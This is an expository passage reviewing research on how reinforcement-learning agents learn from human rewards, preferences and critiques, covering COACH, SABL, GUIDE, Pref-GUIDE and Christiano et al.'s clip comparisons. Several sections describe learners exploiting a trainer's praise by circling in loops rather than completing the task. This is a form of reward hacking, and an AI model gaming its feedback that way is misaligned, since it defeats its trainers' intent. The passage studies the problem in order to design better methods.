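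Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), reported both experiments again in more detail and added five more. One tested whether mixing words and physical rewards on the scale had influenced people. It had no noticeable effect: 36 of 40 people created loops with a purely physical scale and 35 of 40 with a purely verbal one. In another, the dog behaved perfectly for seven days before the loop. The 41 teachers gradually reduced their praise for steps along the path without stopping it, and the loop's average total fell to +0.19, not significantly different from zero. The reward for a correct step therefore depended partly on how well the dog already behaved, which neither reading of the reward allows for. COACH, a later method, treats rewards as relative to the learner's current behaviour.

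The last three experiments used programs that actually learned from the feedback. Each involved 180 people, divided among six programs. Four programs added up rewards, and the other two treated each reward as evidence about which moves the teacher wanted. One of those two started with 2,592 possible policies, all equally likely, and raised the probability of those that fitted the feedback. In such a program, praising a correct move again only confirms that it is correct, so the dog has no reason to go round and earn the praise twice.

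People taught all six programs to stay on the path. They were more successful at getting the two evidence-based programs to go all the way to the house in all three experiments, whether the dog sometimes moved at random, the dog never did, or the learner appeared as a four-year-old child. Teachers did not reduce their praise for steps along the path when a program exploited it. Simulated teachers, unlike the people, gave a large reward for reaching the house and none for the earlier steps. They could train all six programs, so the task was possible for the programs that added up rewards.

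Knox and Stone's trainers had seemed to adapt, giving more criticism when the discount factor was high. This is compatible with what Ho and colleagues found about rewards for correct steps, because Knox and Stone measured the overall balance of praise and criticism, which shifts when a robot makes more mistakes. A trainer can criticise a circling robot more often and still praise every correct step that keeps it circling.

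These experiments are good evidence against treating people's rewards as amounts to add up, at least in small tasks with a known route. They are weaker evidence that each reward judges a single action. When Ho and colleagues sorted the 39 people in the first experiment by their feedback, 15 fell into a group that rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 mostly rewarded the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house, so they were apparently rewarding the kind of place it had reached. A robot with a discount factor of 0 doesn't add up this praise, but it wrongly treats it as a judgement of each action. If the teacher praises both directions equally, the robot has no reason to walk towards the house.

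Other researchers have also treated feedback as messages. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) designed two algorithms that interpret feedback according to both the behaviour a trainer wants and the trainer's strategy. Sarin, Ho and colleagues, in *Punishment*, found that people expect harmless punishments that send a message to be as effective as harmful ones.

### What each reading asks of the trainer

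With a discount factor of 0, the trainer has to judge actions throughout the task. In the 30-cell grid, that means getting the robot to prefer the right move in each of the 19 cells along the route, and in any other cell it enters. The trainer also has to know which moves are right. For example, someone who wants a cup on a shelf can't reliably judge a turn of the robot's wrist if they can't tell which turn will make the grasp easier. And if something blocks the usual route, the trainer has to teach the robot a new route, because it has only learned the moves people approved of.

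With a high discount factor, the trainer could in principle judge only the outcome. Suppose the trainer gives +1 for the last of the 19 moves and nothing for the rest. With a discount factor of 0.99, value iteration carries this reward back to the first move, which is then worth 0.99¹⁸, or about 0.83, ignoring rewards from later trips. The robot can then plan the whole route from one reward. At 0.7, the first move is worth only about 0.0016, and at 0 it is worth nothing.

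The trainer can't judge an outcome until the robot reaches the goal, which may take a long time without guidance or a demonstration. The program also needs to know where its actions lead, and the trainer has to avoid praising the steps on the way so generously that the robot repeats them in a loop. The teachers in Ho and colleagues' study kept praising those steps even when the praise wasn't working. Knox and Stone thought it better to choose a discount factor that suits the way people already give rewards than to instruct trainers to reward only outcomes. For practical use at the time, they recommended that robots learn from immediate reward alone. For future research, they saw more promise in high discount factors and continuing tasks, provided someone could solve the problem of local planning.

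## COACH and rewards that compare an action with usual behaviour

Ho and colleagues' teachers praised a correct step less once the dog had behaved perfectly for several days. The teachers may have been getting tired, or they may have used praise to mean "better than usual", which no longer applied. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) looked for evidence that fatigue could not explain. It tested whether people would praise an action from a learner that had been behaving badly and criticise the same action from one that had been behaving well.

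### One step after three different histories

People recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told them that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed them examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After each move, people gave feedback on a slider much like Ho and colleagues' scale. The researchers coded this feedback from −50 to 50, with negative numbers for punishment.

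The dog made three trips, all scripted. Its behaviour on the first two depended on the group, but on the third every dog took the detour. Everyone therefore judged the same first step from the same tile on that trip:

| Behaviour on the first two trips | Mean feedback on the step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen a bad dog gave significantly different feedback from each of the other two groups (p < 0.01). Those two groups did not differ significantly from each other. The paper does not give the number of participants.

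Fatigue might weaken feedback, but it would not turn criticism into praise, so the result is good evidence that people take the learner's earlier behaviour into account. If they had compared the step only with that behaviour, though, a dog that always took the detour should have received feedback near zero. Instead, it received the harshest feedback on average. People probably also compared the step with the route they wanted, and some may have been losing patience with a dog that had ignored them for two trips.

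### Why the same action can earn praise early and none later

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that a person's reward is close to the action's advantage, which is how much better or worse the action is than what the current policy would achieve on average:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards. V(s) is the average of these values over all actions, weighted by how often the policy chooses each one.

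Suppose a robot arm can knock a cup over, grip it by the rim or grip it by the handle, and any of these actions ends the attempt. The three outcomes are worth 0, 6 and 10, respectively.

| Stage of training | Knocks over / rim / handle | Average value | Advantage of rim | Advantage of handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% / 10% / 10% | 1.6 | +4.4 | +8.4 |
| Middle | 20% / 60% / 20% | 5.6 | +0.4 | +4.4 |
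| Late | 0% / 0% / 100% | 10 | −4 | 0 |

The trainer praises the arm strongly for gripping the handle early on, and gives no feedback once the arm always does it. The trainer also praises the arm for gripping the rim at first but criticises it later, although the value of that grip never changes. Similarly, animal trainers click when a dog turns its head slightly, and later click only for a full circle. MacGlashan and colleagues note that behaviour analysts teach trainers to do this, and also to reward large improvements more than small ones.

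### How COACH changes the policy

The researchers built this idea into an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). In an actor-critic method, the actor is the policy, and the critic is a part of the program that estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. COACH replaces the critic's estimate with the person's reward. The version for fast robots repeats these steps:

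1. The robot chooses an action at random, with the probabilities that its policy gives.
2. The program adds up the rewards that have arrived since the last step. Call the total f.
3. It goes back a fixed number of steps, d, to allow for the person's reaction time. It then works out how to adjust the policy to make the action from that step more likely.
4. It adds this adjustment to an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions. Before doing so, it multiplies the existing trace by a decay factor λ (lambda) between 0 and 1.
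5. It changes the policy by α × f × the trace, where α is the learning rate.

In symbols, the fourth step is

e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where e is the trace, π(s, a) is the probability of the action, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to move the policy's parameters to raise that probability fastest. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the robot's having fewer chances to learn about actions it rarely takes.

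A positive f makes the recorded actions more likely, and a negative f makes them less likely. Suppose an arm opens or closes its gripper with equal probability, and the person sends +1 for closing it. With α at 0.1, λ at 0 and a standard policy that stores one preference per action, the probability of closing rises from 50 to 52.5 per cent. If the probability was already 90 per cent, the same +1 raises it only to 90.2 per cent.

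MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the rewards equal the advantage on average. It still converges if the person's rewards in a given state are all too high or too low by the same amount, so the person does not have to know the policy's average exactly. But people cannot see the policy's probabilities and have to estimate them from what the robot does.

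### How far back a reward reaches

With λ at 0.95, an action has 0.95ᵏ of its original weight after k more steps. If the robot takes 30 steps a second, the weight halves after about 13.5 steps, or 0.45 seconds, and falls to 21 per cent after one second and 5 per cent after two.

TAMER's delay window can treat several reaction times as equally likely, but this trace always gives the most weight to the action exactly d steps back. On their robot, MacGlashan and colleagues set d to 6 steps, or 0.2 seconds, although they expected people to take between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds to react. If someone takes 0.5 seconds, the action they meant gets only 63 per cent of the weight given to the newest action in the trace, and every action between the two also outweighs it. As in Mountain Car, this matters mainly when the action has just changed.

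A single decay factor cannot suit both a brief turn and a long manoeuvre. COACH therefore keeps several traces, each with its own decay factor (λ), and the trainer chooses which one a reward uses. On the robot, the +1 and −1 buttons used a trace with λ = 0.95, and the +4 button used one with λ = 0.9999, which takes almost four minutes to lose half its weight.

With the +4 button, the trainer could reward a long stretch of behaviour but could not mark where it began. Each behaviour took less than two minutes to teach, so a +4 could strengthen actions from the whole session, including mistakes. The trainer also could not choose a reward's size separately from how far back it reached, and could not punish a long stretch.

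### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

The robot was a TurtleBot, a small wheeled base with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds it drove forward or backward, turned left or right, or did nothing. One of the researchers trained it with a Nintendo Wii controller, using a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. COACH learned all five behaviours:

- **Push–pull:** approach the ball when it is far away and back off when it is near.
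- **Hide:** back away from the ball when it is near and turn away when it is far.
- **Ball following:** drive to the ball.
- **Alternate:** go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder.
- **Cylinder navigation:** drive to the cylinder.

For the last of these, the trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and pressed +4. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

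The same trainer also used TAMER, which learned the first three behaviours but not the last two. It tended to forget earlier lessons when it learned new ones, and the researchers constructed a case that showed why. They rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still when it saw the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once more for staying still, it drove forward.

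TAMER predicts how much reward an action will earn, and a reward smaller than predicted lowers the prediction for that action. Suppose it predicts 5 for staying and 4 for driving forward. The person gives a single +1 for staying, meaning "yes, keep doing that". With a learning rate of 0.3, the prediction for staying falls to 5 + 0.3 × (1 − 5) = 3.8, so driving forward now has the higher prediction. In COACH, by contrast, any positive reward strengthens the actions in the trace.

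This explains a weakness in TAMER, but the robot study does not show how much of COACH's success came from treating rewards as comparisons. COACH also had the long trace, and the researchers say TAMER failed to learn from the ball as a lure because it lacked one. The only trainer was a coauthor who deliberately gave less praise as the robot improved, which suits COACH. The researchers had also designed the robot's visual features specifically for the ball and the cylinder.

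### Three learners and three kinds of simulated feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues also compared COACH with Q-learning and TAMER on an 8-by-5 grid with a row of bad cells between the start and the goal. A simulated trainer gave one of three kinds of feedback, and the researchers ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times.

| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
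| +5 at the goal, −1 in a bad cell, otherwise 0 | Learned the task | Could fail to learn | Poor with λ at 0, reasonable with λ at 0.9 |
| The same, plus +1 for each correct move | Got caught in loops | Slightly better than COACH | Good |
| The advantage of each move | Still failing after 100 episodes in 14% of runs | Never improved in 29% of runs | Best |

COACH was the only learner that worked with all three, but it needed a trace when the reward came mainly at the goal. The results for TAMER are less informative than they look. According to the formula in the paper, this version added each reward to a running total for the action, whereas ordinary TAMER corrects a prediction. The two versions can respond very differently when a trainer gradually gives less praise.

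### Deep COACH and stored comparisons

The TurtleBot's policy was a weighted sum of hand-designed features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), Arumugam, Lee and colleagues instead used a neural network that learned from images in the game Minecraft. They set the delay to one step, which they describe as just over a second. A footnote gives a rate of four actions a second, which would make the delay a quarter of a second. The longer figure fits better with their sessions, in which about 500 steps took 10 to 15 minutes.

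Deep COACH stores each reward with up to ten of the steps that led to it and starts a new window after every reward, so a reward never applies to steps before the previous reward. With the decay factor λ at 0.35, the last step in a long window gets about 65 per cent of the total weight, the one before it 23 per cent and the one before that 8 per cent.

The program trains on these windows repeatedly, as Deep TAMER does, but rewards that compare an action with current behaviour can become outdated as that behaviour changes. In the cup example, praise for gripping the rim is right early on and wrong later, but the stored reward remains +1. Deep COACH multiplies each stored action's contribution by the action's current probability divided by its probability when the robot took it. If the probability of gripping the rim has fallen from 50 to 5 per cent, the old praise counts for a tenth as much,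 but it still counts as praise for an action the person would now criticise.

Another mismatch comes from how the agent acts. It always takes the most probable action so that its behaviour is easier to follow, but the program keeps the probabilities fairly even so that a few rewards can change which action is most probable. The trainer sees the agent do the same thing every time, although that action may be only slightly more probable than the others. The trainer's idea of usual behaviour is then quite different from the policy's average.

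Two of the researchers taught the agent to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room clockwise, each with fewer than 100 rewards. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block. On patrol it often stopped, and it sometimes forgot what it had learned and did not recover. Deep COACH also lapsed briefly, which Arumugam and colleagues attributed to training on stored feedback, but it usually recovered. The original COACH did poorly when it had to learn from general image features.

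Arumugam and colleagues took the decline in feedback during training as a sign that the feedback depended on the agent's policy. But when the agent was learning to reach the block, most of the feedback was criticism of wrong actions, and a trainer with fixed standards would also criticise less often as the agent made fewer mistakes.

### Whether one algorithm can serve different trainers

A designer may not know in advance whether a trainer will score immediate results, mark actions as right or wrong, or compare them with usual behaviour. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, asked whether one algorithm could learn from all three. They found that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy with the first two kinds of feedback, because it has no discount factor. In their example, going left earns 4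 and then 10, while going right earns 10 immediately. Going right is better if the discount factor γ is below 0.6, but COACH behaves as if γ were 1 and goes left.

Their variant, E-COACH, starts a new trace in each episode, does not let it decay, and multiplies each reward by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the episode began. Every reward then counts towards all the earlier actions in the episode. Shah and colleagues argue that this works for each kind of feedback:

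- **Reward feedback** scores the immediate result of each step. Over an episode, an action collects the discounted rewards that follow it, which on average add up to its value.
- **Policy feedback** is 1 if the action matches the trainer's target policy and 0 if it does not. Only a policy that always matches the target collects 1 at every step.
- **Advantage feedback** from later steps averages zero, because those actions are sometimes better and sometimes worse than usual. The action's own advantage is what remains.

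The argument for policy feedback compares sums of rewards over an endless task. If the task ends at the goal, a loop that earns some reward can be worth more than finishing, as in the discounting experiments. The argument also assumes that E-COACH finds a nearly optimal policy for the feedback it gets, but the general proof guarantees only a local optimum or a saddle point, where learning can stall.

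In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback, so the loops did not prevent learning there. TAMER did badly with reward feedback and had difficulty with advantage feedback. No people took part, and the analysis assumes consistent, immediate feedback. The factor γᵗ would be a problem on a fast robot, because at 30 steps a second and with γ at 0.99, a reward ten seconds into an episode counts for only 5 per cent of its original value.

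### When the trainer sends nothing

COACH leaves the policy unchanged when no reward arrives. This fits the idea of advantage, since an action about as good as usual should earn about zero. But silence can also be a judgment, as when a dog trainer gives treats for correct actions and does nothing about mistakes. Loftin, Peng and colleagues, in *Learning Something from Nothing*, point out that coding silence as 0 does not settle what a program should do. The program could keep the action because 0 is better than −1, or try another because that might earn +1.

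Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, studied how often people stay silent after right and wrong actions. Their participants trained a virtual dog to chase away rats, one of which appeared every two seconds. The dog ran to one of the four edges of the screen, and the trainer could reward it, punish it or do nothing. The researchers sorted the sessions by whether people responded to more than half of the correct actions and more than half of the incorrect ones:

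| How people gave feedback | Volunteers (sessions) | Mechanical Turk (sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Usually rewarded correct actions and punished wrong ones | 93 | 446 |
| Mainly rewarded | 125 | 59 |
| Mainly punished | 6 | 4 |
| Rarely responded | 3 | 10 |

Very few people mainly punished. The share who mainly rewarded differed between the volunteers and the Mechanical Turk trainers, probably in part because some of the volunteers came from online dog-training communities. In the first volunteer study, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to rely on rewards. On Mechanical Turk, trainers earned a bonus if the dog learned well, which gave them a reason to respond to every action.

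Loftin and colleagues' SABL algorithm uses the trainer's habits to interpret silence. Suppose that each of the four edges is equally likely to be the right one, that the trainer misjudges 5 per cent of actions, and that the dog runs to one edge and gets no response:

| Trainer's habit | Silence after an action they think is right | Silence after one they think is wrong | Probability that the edge was right, after silence |
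|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly rewards | 10% | 90% | 5% |
| Mainly punishes | 90% | 10% | 67% |
| Does both | 10% | 10% | 25%, unchanged |

If the program assumes the wrong habit, it will mistake silent disapproval for approval. A second version, I-SABL, infers the trainer's habit during training. Once explicit rewards and punishments have shown which action is right for some rats, it can check how often the trainer was silent after right and wrong actions in those cases.

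In the first volunteer study, SABL learned the task completely in 53 per cent of sessions, compared with 17 and 19 per cent for two programs that treated feedback as numerical rewards. The researchers had set SABL to assume that trainers both reward and punish, which makes silence uninformative, so its advantage did not come from interpreting silence better. The second study is a better test of whether interpreting silence helps, because it compared this version of SABL with I-SABL. I-SABL needed significantly fewer steps to learn the whole task (p = 0.01), but it did not learn the first half or three quarters significantly faster. Only 26 people completed training with at least one dog.

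A trainer's habits can also change during a session. In the first volunteer study, people moved from mainly rewarding to also punishing in 10 of 144 sessions, perhaps because they began to single out mistakes once the dog was mostly right. If SABL assumes that a trainer mainly rewards, two silences outweigh one earlier reward for the same action, given the probabilities in the example. SABL could therefore abandon a correct action when the trainer stops praising it because the dog has learned it. I-SABL can revise its estimate of the trainer's habit, but it assumes that the habit stays the same for the whole session. COACH avoids abandoning the action because silence leaves its policy unchanged, but for the same reason it learns nothing from a treat that the trainer deliberately withheld.

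The dog in Loftin and colleagues' study acted once every two seconds, so people had time to respond to each action, and their silence could also be feedback on it. The TurtleBot acted about 30 times a second. Even someone who pressed a button every second would leave 29 of every 30 actions without a response, and most of those silences would not be feedback on the action.

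## GUIDE and the rating of stretches of behaviour

When a person trains a fast robot with single button presses, most of its actions get no response. In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), people instead rated the learner continuously, so every step received a number. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) then turned the same ratings into judgments about which of two short stretches of behaviour was better. Other researchers have asked people to compare video clips, or to mark where good behaviour ends and bad behaviour begins.

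### A rating for every step

In GUIDE, the trainer watches a simulated agent and hovers the mouse over a window beside it. The mouse's position gives a rating from −1 to 1, and the trainer doesn't have to click. The program reads a rating at every decision step, about twice a second, and adds it to the reward that the task itself provides:

reward = human rating + task reward

The agent then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning with a discount factor of 0.99. GUIDE therefore treats ratings as rewards to add up, which led to endless circling in Knox and Stone's experiments. Two of GUIDE's three tasks have some protection against this, because each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives +10. If the program adds these rewards to the ratings without rescaling, even the highest rating only cancels the penalty for a step, so circling can't produce a positive total.

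While the person is rating, a neural network learns to predict the rating from the state and action. After ten minutes the person leaves, and the network supplies the ratings for another ten minutes. Zhang and colleagues assume that a person always gives about the same rating to the same action in the same state. In the COACH experiment, however, people judged the same step differently depending on how the dog had behaved before.

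With continuous rating, a mouse that stays where it is presumably goes on sending its last value, so the program can't distinguish a steady opinion from a lapse of attention. With a button, a trainer who looks away sends nothing.

### One delay for all trainers

GUIDE moves every rating back by a fixed time and assigns it to whatever the agent was doing then, rather than using a credit window like TAMER's. The shift is 2 seconds in a bowling game and 1 second in the other two tasks. Zhang and colleagues chose these values after trying the tasks themselves and used them for every trainer.

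At two ratings a second, a shift of 1 second is two steps. The program therefore assigns each rating one step too early if the trainer responds in half a second, and one step too late if the trainer takes a second and a half. As in Mountain Car, the error matters mainly when the agent has just changed what it is doing.

The trainers also took six cognitive tests, including one of reaction time. In the fastest-moving task, those with quicker reflexes tended to train better agents, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a closer match between ratings and actions. A fixed shift would have this effect, although people with quick reflexes may also have followed the game better. The program could have used each trainer's own delay, measured beforehand, but it did not.

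### Results from fifty trainers

Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 adults who had no experience with the tasks or the algorithms. Each person trained agents in three games:

- **Bowling:** the agent chooses where to release the ball, when to start steering it and in which direction.
- **Find Treasure:** the agent searches a maze of which it can see only the parts it has explored.
- **Hide-and-Seek:** the agent chases a programmed opponent through a maze.

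In Bowling, all the methods performed about equally well. In the two mazes, GUIDE succeeded up to 30 per cent more often than the same learning algorithm without a trainer, and it reached that algorithm's level in half the time. It also beat an updated version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points, averaged over all 50 trainers.

These results show that the ratings added something useful to the task reward, but not that continuous ratings are better than button presses, because the Deep TAMER agents differed from GUIDE in more than the interface. They learned only from the trainer's feedback, and they used a credit window instead of a fixed shift. A version of GUIDE with two buttons would have isolated the effect of the interface, but Zhang and colleagues did not include one as a baseline.

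The 15 people with the best cognitive test scores trained better agents than the group as a whole. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 7.522 between test rankings and agents' performance, which must be a misprint, since a correlation can't exceed 1.

### Turning ratings into comparisons

If a trainer's standards rise during a session, early and late ratings are not on the same scale. Suppose a trainer first rates exploring the maze at +0.6, then later rates exploring at −0.2 and heading for the treasure at +0.3. If three quarters of the exploring happened early, a network that fits the ratings directly will predict 0.4 for exploring (0.75 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.2) and only 0.3 for heading for the treasure. An agent that learns from this network may keep exploring when it should fetch the treasure.

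Comparing only ratings from the same period gives the right order. The early ratings put exploring above standing still, and the later ones put heading for the treasure above exploring. Pref-GUIDE makes such comparisons as follows:

1. It treats three consecutive images, with the agent's actions, as one short stretch of behaviour that has one rating.
2. It takes ten stretches in a row, covering five seconds, and pairs each with every other. This gives 45 pairs.
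3. In each pair, it labels the stretch with the higher rating as the preferred one. If the ratings differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale, or 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, it labels the two as equally good.
4. It trains a network to give higher rewards to the preferred stretches, and this network replaces the person.

If the window moves forward one rating at a time, 1,200 ratings from ten minutes of training produce 10,755 different pairs. The network gets more training examples, but no new judgments from the person.

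Ji and Chen designed the short window to deal with changing standards and the 5 per cent margin to deal with small, meaningless mouse movements. As evidence of inconsistency, they show stretches at least 100 steps apart that look almost identical but received very different ratings. Rising standards could explain this, but so could inattention or a badly chosen delay. The window doesn't correct timing errors, and it may make them more harmful. If one of the ten ratings in a window belongs to a neighbouring step, it affects 9 of the 45 pairs.

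### What the comparisons improved

Ji and Chen reused the ratings that GUIDE's 50 trainers gave, along with the partly trained agents as they were when the people left. They changed only how the program learned to replace the person, then let the agents train for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in each maze. Most of the experiments so far changed several things at once, but this one compares two interpretations of the same feedback.

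Pref-GUIDE beat GUIDE in all three tasks with the ratings of the 15 people who had done best on the cognitive tests. Removing either the window or the margin made the agents worse. But with the ratings of all 50 people, Pref-GUIDE did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure. Local comparisons apparently help when a careful trainer's standards drift, but can't correct ratings that were poor to begin with.

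In a second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, the networks trained on all 50 people each judge every pair, and the average of their votes becomes the label. This version gave the best results in all three tasks, and in the mazes it beat a reward function that experts had designed. But it needs many people to have taught the same task, so it would be of little use to someone teaching a robot a habit specific to their own kitchen.

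### Comparing pairs of clips

Unlike Pref-GUIDE's trainers, people in an earlier method compared behaviour directly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people two clips of a simulated robot, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and asked which was better. People could also answer that the clips were equally good or that they couldn't compare them.

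The program predicts a reward for every step and adds up the predictions within each clip. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals, it estimates the probability that a person will prefer the first clip as

P(first preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Chess ratings work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the probability that one beats the other. The program adjusts its predicted rewards to make people's answers as probable as possible. Meanwhile, the robot uses reinforcement learning to earn as much predicted reward as it can.

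With 700 answers, simulated robots performed nearly as well as robots that learned from the true reward function. No one had written a reward function for a backflip, but one robot learned to do backflips from 900 answers, which one or more of the researchers gave in less than an hour.

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them. On the simulated robots, comparisons also worked much better than scores when a program supplied both without error. They thought this was because the size of the rewards varied so much. Some of the benefit of comparisons may therefore be unrelated to human inconsistency. The same could be true of Pref-GUIDE, although GUIDE's ratings vary over a much smaller range.

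### Which step within the clip

Suppose that the predicted rewards in one clip of a robot arm add up to 3, and those in another add up to 2. The probability that a person prefers the first is

e³ / (e³ + e²) = 20.09 / (20.09 + 7.39) ≈ 0.73

The formula uses only the totals, so the program can divide the 3 among the steps of the first clip in any way without changing the result:

| Reach | Turn wrist | Close gripper | Lift | Total | Chance that the person prefers this clip |
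|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3 | 73% |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 73% |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | −1 | 3 | 73% |

A clip therefore identifies which stretch of behaviour the person judged, because the person saw where it began and ended, but not which step within it led to the judgment. In the last row, the program would teach the robot to avoid lifting the cup.

The overall level of the rewards is also undetermined. Adding 1 to every step of two four-step clips raises their totals from 3 and 2 to 7 and 6, but the probability is still 73 per cent. In a task that ends at the goal, such an increase could make circling more rewarding than finishing. Christiano and colleagues replaced endings that depended on the robot's behaviour, such as a fall, with penalties. They did this to keep the endings from revealing the task, but it also removed this danger.

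Comparing clips that combine the steps differently can narrow down what each step is worth. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0, and that people prefer a clip in which the robot turns its wrist and then closes its gripper to a clip of two idle steps 73 per cent of the time. The turn and the closing must then add up to 1. If people also prefer a clip of the turn and an idle step to a clip of the closing and an idle step 88 per cent of the time, the turn must be worth 2 more than the closing. The only values that fit both results are 1.5 for the turn and −0.5 for the closing, so people liked the original clip despite the way the gripper closed.

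In practice, a program rarely has enough answers about one pair to measure such percentages. It relies on the network to predict similar rewards for similar steps, so that answers about many different clips help to estimate each step's reward. This can't separate the reward for the turn from the reward for the closing if the two always occur together, just as more feedback can't separate two steps in TAMER if they always share the same credit.

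More answers of the same kind may never remove the doubt completely. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out that several reward functions can fit the same comparisons even with unlimited data. They add that this is harmless if all those functions lead to the same outcome. If the robot must grasp a cup before lifting it, and always lifts it afterwards, moving some reward from the lift to the grasp won't change the outcome, but it may matter if the robot later learns to grasp things it should leave on the table.

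### Extra assumptions about the steps

Some programs handle the remaining doubt by making an assumption about how rewards are distributed. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, penalise predicted rewards that are large or change abruptly from one step to the next. If four steps have a total reward of 3, this favours assigning 0.75 to each, although the program has no evidence that the person liked all four equally.

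They also asked people why they preferred a path, and got answers such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The program can learn more from these reasons than from a preference alone, because an arm or a vehicle can follow a short path that passes too close to an obstacle. With 350 human comparisons, a simulated off-road robot reached its goal without a collision in 77.5 per cent of runs, compared with 67.5 per cent without the human reward. This difference shows the effect of the whole human reward, not of the reasons alone.

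*Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) instead gives more of the reward to the steps that best predict what happens later in the clip. This relies on evidence that people judging behaviour attend to only some of what they see, but the steps they notice need not be the most predictive ones. *PAWS* (2026) largely avoids the question by updating the policy from the value of a whole segment rather than from separate estimates for each step.

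All this assumes that people judge a clip by what happens in it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that people's preferences also depend on the value of the states in which clips start and end. Someone may prefer a clip that ends with the gripper beside the cup to one that ends with it across the table, even if neither shows a grasp. The person is then judging what the robot can do next, but a program that only adds up rewards will attribute the preference to rewards within the clip.

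Longer clips would show more of the consequences, but the reward would have to be divided among more steps. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this trade-off. Comparing complete runs makes it harder to tell which step mattered, while summed rewards poorly predict how people judge short segments.

### Marking the good and bad parts

The clips in Christiano and colleagues' method have a fixed length, so one clip may contain both a good approach and a bad grasp. In Cui and Niekum's *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, the robot presents a complete path, and the teacher divides it by marking the points where the behaviour changes from good to bad or back, then labels the parts between them. For paths of eight steps, an average of about two marks gave the program a label for every step.

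The program treats each step in a good part as one of the best available actions, and each step in a bad part as a mistake. This is more specific than a comparison, but it depends on what the teacher means by a bad part. If the arm takes a wrong turn and then recovers as well as possible, a teacher may mark everything after the wrong turn as bad, including the recovery. The program would then learn to avoid the right response to an error.

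Cui and Niekum tested this with a program as the teacher and left a study with human teachers for later. The program knew the best action in every state, so it could label the recovery correctly. They found that marking paths took less effort than demonstrating separate actions, but they had assumed that placing a mark takes as much effort as giving a demonstration.

Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2022), in *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, had people mark where bad behaviour began and ended while the robot was acting. The program labelled the robot's behaviour as good from the start of each attempt. When the teacher pressed a button, it discarded all further steps until the teacher pressed the button again. The teacher didn't have to replay a recording, but a late press left bad steps among the good ones. The robot acted 20 times a second, so a half-second delay would leave in ten bad steps.

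In a study with 12 people and a simulated arm, robots that learned from these marks alone succeeded in 81, 41, 42 and 32 per cent of attempts at four tasks. When people could also correct the arm's movements, the success rate was at least 90 per cent on every task. Chisari and colleagues blamed the poor results partly on imprecise timing. The marks also gave the robot no information about what it should have done instead, so the study doesn't show how much better a recording would have worked.

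### Reviewing recordings or judging live

With a recording, the person can watch the whole clip before answering, so reaction time no longer matters, but they give fewer judgments. Christiano and colleagues' paid reviewers took 3 to 5 seconds to answer an average question, or 120 to 200 answers in ten minutes. A GUIDE trainer gives about 1,200 ratings in the same time, though neighbouring ratings often reflect the same opinion.

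Clip length also affects how much effort people must put in. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave the program more information per answer but less per frame watched. Very short clips were also inefficient, because people needed time to understand what they were seeing. The researchers therefore used the shortest clips that avoided this problem.

Recordings are the better choice when a robot practises far more than anyone could watch. Christiano and colleagues' simulated agents needed feedback on less than 1 per cent of their experience, and the program could try to pick the most informative clips. But people can't do all the reviewing at the start. When the program learned only from early clips of the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them.

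When a physical arm trains for half an hour, someone probably has to stand beside it for safety, so rating it live takes little extra time. The person can also respond before the robot repeats a mistake. Reviewing the session afterwards would take more time and require a way to display and mark the recording. Pref-GUIDE is a compromise in which the trainer judges live and the program makes the comparisons later, but any mistakes in the timing of the ratings remain. Taking control of the robot also allows a comparison between what the robot was doing and what the person did instead.

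## Late human takeovers and the search for the earlier error

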